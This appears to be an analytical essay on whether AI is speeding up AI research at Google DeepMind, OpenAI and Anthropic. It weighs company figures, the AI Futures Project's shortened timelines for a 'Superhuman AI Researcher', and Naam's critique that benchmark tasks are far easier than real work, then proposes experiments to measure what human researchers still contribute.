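Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the company's usual trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Yet its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

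OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the company's agents' success rate on individual research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Their ability was very uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring a model's training but only 35% at starting it.

| Company | Evidence about speed | Role of people |
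|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, according to METR | Progress about twice as fast as before | Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, October | No significant speed-up | People steer or contribute to 88% of code changes |
| Google DeepMind's chief, November | AI a major factor in recent gains | No figure |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months | "Still central" |

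Google DeepMind's two statements can both be true. AI might contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays the same, if research is getting harder as fast as AI makes researchers more productive. AI would then be preventing a slowdown in AI research, roughly as the internet may have done for science. The companies may also differ in how much research they have handed over to AI. But a chief executive has commercial reasons to say that the company's AI is improving itself, and a figure that METR has checked against internal data deserves more weight than an interview.

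### The forecasts and a critic

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

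They calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling when causes multiply (2^0.8). Under their own model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%. Speeding up progress this much would take more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, if chips and spending kept growing at their usual rates, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as before for effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast.

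| Method | Expected date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

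These methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, so they aren't independent. The result also depends on where the true acceleration falls within METR's range. In one version of the forecast, the extra speed from AI grows from 20% in May to 70% in November. If the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the low end of that range, and AI still caused 80% of it, the extra speed in November would be 23%, hardly more than in May.

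The group has moved its forecasts in both directions before. At the end of 2025 it lengthened them, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Their readiness to publish their errors is admirable, but since one report can move the forecast this much, the next may move it again.

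Naam argues that the forecasts rely on tests that are far easier than real work. He estimates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's tests and the Epoch index give time horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and broken tools, which could explain some of the failures on short tasks.

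A gap of this size wouldn't delay AI for long if real-world ability grew as fast as test scores. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-world time horizon at 80% success is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at that lower success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. A company can use an unreliable agent if its work is easy to check, but it can't leave such an agent to run a research programme alone.

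### What would show that people still matter?

For now, organisations of people and AI agents are improving AI, and no AI system is doing it alone. This fits the plural view quite well. But the people involved work for a few companies, and the newest gains come mostly from better models and more computers, so these gains aren't evidence that connecting more of humanity would have a similar effect.

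The share of work that involves people is a poor measure of how much they matter. Someone who approves every change an agent proposes may improve none of them, while a researcher who spends ten minutes choosing the right problem may determine the result of a month's work. For example, OpenAI's ten thousand agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations because people had assigned them that problem.

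A more informative question is what a company would give up to keep its people or its AI. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The answer would be 100% for a Superhuman AI Researcher. These trades were hypothetical, and three months is too short to reveal everything a team would lose by giving up colleagues, but asking the same question every few months would show whether AI was replacing people or still depended on them.

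A company could get even better evidence from an experiment. It could give the same models and computing budget to two sets of research projects, with people choosing the directions in one set and AI agents choosing them in the other. If the projects directed by people produced better models, the human contribution would still matter, even if people wrote very little of the code. The company could also vary the number of researchers, because a few people with excellent judgement might be essential even if adding a thousand more made no difference. Only a benefit from the extra thousand would support the idea that connecting more human minds speeds up progress.
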